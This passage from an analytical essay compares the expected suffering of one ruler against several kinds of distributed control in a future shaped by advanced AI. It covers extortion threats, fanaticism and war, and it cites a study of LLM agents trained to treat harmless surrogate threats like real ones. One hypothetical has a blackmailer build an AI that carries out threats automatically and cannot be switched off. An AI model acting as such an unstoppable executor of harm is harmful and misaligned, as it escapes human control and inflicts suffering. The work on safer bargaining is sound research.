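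Two sides sometimes have little to gain from a deal because their aims are incompatible, as with the followers of different gods. This is true of a group that wants as much torment as possible and a group that wants none, unless they also want other things they can trade.

People may also refuse to trade things they consider sacred. Tomasik notes that offering money for such things tends to make people less willing to compromise, though they may accept something else they hold sacred. A ruler who thinks God demands the punishment of heretics probably won't stop punishing them in exchange for control of a few galaxies. Zealots can also stop others from making a deal. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* points out that Jewish and Muslim fundamentalists have assassinated their own leaders for being willing to compromise over the Holy Land.

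Even a deal that everyone accepts needs enforcement, and distance makes that hard. Our galaxy belongs to a supercluster about 110 million light-years across. If representatives met at its centre, a message from the edge would take 55 million years to reach them. Whoever controlled a distant galaxy could break their promises and destroy the inspectors, and the other parties might never be able to prove it. Tomasik thinks enforcement would work better if every galaxy had a mix of groups that could watch each other. He also thinks it would be easiest to agree on terms before anyone leaves, but he doubts that minds that keep learning and changing would honour them for billions of years.

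Neighbours who know about cruelty don't always intervene. North Korea's economy is worth only about $30 billion, yet its ability to do enormous damage deters others from removing its government. Defence may be even easier in space, so *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* warns that fanatics who controlled just 1 percent of the reachable universe could cause astronomical suffering indefinitely. Other powers might also stay out because they respected sovereignty or didn't care enough.

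The historical record is mixed on how well states restrain one another. Foreign armies ended the rule of the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge, which protest at home had failed to do. The United States, however, entered the Second World War only after Japan attacked it. Because power was shared, other states were able to intervene, but they had little reason to do so for the victims' sake.

### Why threats pay

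Buying off sadists also gives other people a reason to pose as sadists. In an example from Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob hands over some of his resources. She plans to do it only because Bob would hate it. Whether or not he gives in, Bob will probably think the world would have been better without Alice.

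People who give suffering a high weight are the natural targets. Suppose Alice can fill one star system with suffering, and Bob could fill each of his with an equal amount of happiness. To prevent the suffering, Bob would give up as many as w star systems. Say Alice demands half of that, and loses her own star system if Bob refuses and she carries out the threat:

| Bob's suffering weight | Alice's demand | Threat pays if Bob's chance of giving in is above |
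|---|---|---|
| 1 | Half a star system | 67% |
| 10 | 5 star systems | 17% |
| 100 | 50 star systems | 2% |

If Bob's weight is 100, Alice could make a hundred such threats, carry out the 97 that fail and still come out ahead, because the three that succeed gain her 150 star systems. High weights therefore make threats profitable even when most of them fail, and the failed threats are the ones that cause suffering.

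Bob could try to prove in advance that he will never give in, so that Alice gains nothing by threatening him. But she may not believe him, since he would find the consequences of refusing so terrible. She may also have committed herself already. She might build an AI that carries out her threat automatically and that she can't switch off, to make the threat convincing. If Bob has built one that never gives in, and neither learns about the other's machine in time, the suffering happens although neither of them wants it. Ordinary bargaining can fail the same way, for instance if two sides each irrevocably commit to demanding 60 percent of the same resource.

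To trade with Alice, Bob has to tell her what he cares about, which is also what she needs to know to threaten him. If Alice is a fanatic, he may expose himself to threats without getting a trade he can rely on, because *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* suggests that fanatics' threats are more believable than their promises.

The overall harm from carrying out threats depends partly on w, the weight on suffering. Suppose distributed control produces 0.40 units of happiness, and people use 1 percent of all resources to carry out threats. If those resources produce as much suffering as they could have produced happiness, the future is worth 0.39 at w = 1, zero at w = 40, and less than zero at higher weights. At w = 1, the future's value would fall to zero only if the suffering from threats equaled all the happiness. A future with a value below zero would be the "worse than nothing"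 outcome that Forethought warns about.

Threats can do harm even when nobody carries them out. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that people with good values may be less willing to make threats, and so could lose most of their resources to people who are more willing. They would then have less to spend on making others happy. Laws against extortion are the obvious remedy, but MacAskill and Moorhouse aren't sure that everyone would accept such laws or that the laws would last. They also say they haven't studied the problem in much depth. Researchers publish little about it, partly because reading about threats might make people more likely to use them.

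When many people pool their resources for something they all value, a blackmailer can also threaten all of them at once with something they all hate. In its work on moral public goods, Forethought expects most groups to gain more from pooling than they lose to such threats. It says people who care mostly about preventing suffering may be an exception, because they face the same risk from threats but benefit less from the happiness that cooperation creates.

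### Making threats less harmful

One proposal is to redirect threats at something harmless. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested a way to do this with AI agents that make decisions on someone's behalf. Suppose Alice could threaten to spend $100 on adverts attacking Bob's business. Bob can instruct his agent in advance to care as much about stopping Alice from burning $100 as about stopping the adverts. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, which is as likely to work and costs her the same. If the agent refuses her demand and she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing.

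Alice is no worse off than before, so she has little reason to resist the arrangement. But she has no reason to prefer the harmless threat unless Bob's agent is slightly less likely to give in to the harmful one. She must also believe that the agent really cares about burnt money.

The researchers wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money, and checked whether language models gave in to both equally often. Explaining the idea to a model worked poorly, and training it on examples worked best. In another method, which did almost as well as training, the model detected the money-burning threat, translated it into an ordinary one, and responded to the translation without seeing the original. This method had the fewest side effects. When nobody was making a threat but someone might burn money, it changed the models' behaviour by at most 1 to 5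 percent, compared with about 9 percent for the trained models.

This is encouraging evidence that an agent can follow such a policy. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are several generations old, so current ones would probably follow it more easily. But the models could only give in or refuse, and the scenarios didn't test whether a real blackmailer would switch to the harmless threat. A sadist presumably wouldn't switch, because they would enjoy carrying out the harmful threat.

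Redirecting threats is one example of a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how parties bargain that makes all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. DiGiovanni argues in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* that such changes could make conflict between AI systems less harmful without shifting bargaining power or requiring agreement about what is fair. That should make them easier to accept than disarmament. But DiGiovanni warns that AI systems or their human overseers might rule these changes out by making incompatible commitments too early.

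If the method worked, it would narrow the suffering gap more than the happiness gap. Blackmailers would still take resources from people who wanted to create happy lives, but if refused, they would burn money instead of torturing animals.

### Weapons in many hands

Herd's case against sharing power is mainly about weapons. He expects advanced AI to be able to invent new weapons and build still more powerful AI, and compares giving it to everyone with handing out guns that can turn into nuclear bombs. If attacking first brings a large advantage, the people most willing to attack will tend to win. A single weapon without a defence could be fatal, so it wouldn't be enough for defence to beat attack in most areas. If there are ten kinds of weapon and defence has an independent 95 percent chance of working against each, the chance that it works against all ten is about 60 percent.

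Cousin_it replies that defenders will have AI too. If somebody creates a virus in a basement, somebody else's AI can find the cure in another basement. Police drones can shoot down assassins' drones, and a powerful state can detect larger weapons more easily. The bar for threatening the whole world therefore keeps rising, because everybody else's technology improves along with the attacker's. When a commenter objects that weapons of mass destruction keep getting easier to build, he answers that only powerful countries can build nuclear weapons even now, and that powerful countries could always kill enormous numbers of people.

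This is a good reply to the idea that one person with a clever AI could easily conquer the world, but it is less convincing about destruction, because a cure that arrives a month late can't save people who have already died. Cousin_it concedes that someone might invent a machine in their basement that could destroy the universe, and use it to hold everyone to ransom. He thinks other people's AI might find a way to prevent this first, and he considers the danger from overlords much more certain.

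He also argues from history that spreading power to the people it affects has usually gone well. Famines killed millions in India under British rule, and he says they stopped with independence. The example supports governments that answer to their people, but it is weak evidence about giving everyone the means to build weapons. He and Herd largely agree about rivalry between a few powerful people. Rivals who help ordinary people have fewer resources left for winning, so cousin_it expects the winners to be those who care about ordinary people the least.

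How a war affects the suffering gap depends on whether it kills people or leaves someone cruel in charge. A weapon that kills everyone would be terrible, but it would prevent later suffering as well as later happiness. A war won by the most vicious side could be worse than having one ruler from the start. Suppose rivalry has a 30 percent chance of ending with a single winner, and one such winner in ten is malevolent and uses everything for cruelty. Rivalry then adds 0.03 units of expected suffering, as much as the worked example gives for concentrated control, not counting any harm done during the war.

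### Territories, a common government and armed rivals

These arguments apply to different kinds of *distributed control*, of which there are at least three. People could live in independent territories with no authority above them, share a government that sets binding limits on everyone, or be armed rivals who can conquer or destroy one another.

Independent territories provide almost no restraint, because nobody stops a sadist from torturing people at home. Strong defences may prevent conquest but not extortion, because a ruler can still threaten to mistreat animals inside their own borders. A common government could provide much more restraint by banning torture everywhere and punishing extortion. Armed rivals might occasionally invade a neighbour to end its atrocities, but they would also have strong reasons to make threats and might have to carry some out to be believed.

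If τ is the suffering from threats and war under distributed control, the earlier formula becomes:

suffering gap = m × (k − 1 + ρ) − τ

As before, m is the share of people who are malevolent, k is the strength of selection for them among sole rulers, and ρ is restraint. The table keeps the original values of 1 percent for m and 3 for k, so one ruler causes 0.03 units of suffering. It also keeps the happiness gap at 0.20. The values for restraint (0, 0.9 and 0.2) and for threats and war are illustrative guesses.

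| | Cruelty that nobody prevents | Threats and war | Suffering gap | w* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent territories | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.015 | 13 |
| Common government | 0.001 | 0 | 0.029 | 7 |
| Armed rivals | 0.008 | 0.040 | −0.018 | None; one ruler is better at every weight |

Someone who gives suffering a weight of 10 should prefer a common government to one ruler, but one ruler to independent territories. One ruler is better than armed rivals even at a weight of 1, and a higher weight only strengthens that verdict.

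The result for independent territories depends heavily on how much cruel people spend on cruelty. If they use an average of 6 percent of their resources for it instead of all of them, one ruler causes 0.0018 units of suffering and cruelty in the territories causes 0.0006. If threats still cause 0.005, the territories cause more suffering than the ruler, and the suffering gap turns negative. A common government would still cause less than the ruler, but w* would rise from 7 to about 115. Threats might shrink along with cruelty, but they need not, because a blackmailer chooses how much suffering to threaten according to what the victim will pay, and a victim who cares a great deal about suffering will pay to prevent a lot of it.

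All this assumes that one ruler produces more happiness. Suppose distributed control produced 0.65 units of happiness instead of 0.40, while one ruler still produced 0.60. A common government would then be better than one ruler at every weight on suffering. But even if armed rivals could produce that much happiness, w* would be about 2.8, and anyone who gives suffering more weight than that should prefer the ruler.

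Forecasts that power will stay divided don't show which of these arrangements we would get. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* cites forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction website, who gave a 74 percent chance that several actors would have transformative AI instead of one. Those actors could be bound by a treaty, competing in an arms race or separated by sealed borders.

A common government looks best in the table partly because the table leaves out the chance that somebody seizes that government. People would be tempted to seize any authority that could stop torture in every galaxy. Herd thinks that preventing new weapons would take surveillance so thorough that it would amount to concentrated control. He suggests that many parties might run the surveillance jointly, using encryption and AI systems that answer questions about security without revealing anything else, but nobody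 has shown that this would work.

Even so, the risk of a takeover would have to be large to cancel the government's advantage. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that someone seizes the government, and that one in ten of those who might would use everything for cruelty. Expected suffering rises from 0.001 to about 0.011, which is still below the 0.015 for independent territories and the 0.03 for one ruler. It would exceed 0.03 only if the chance of a takeover were above about 29 percent.
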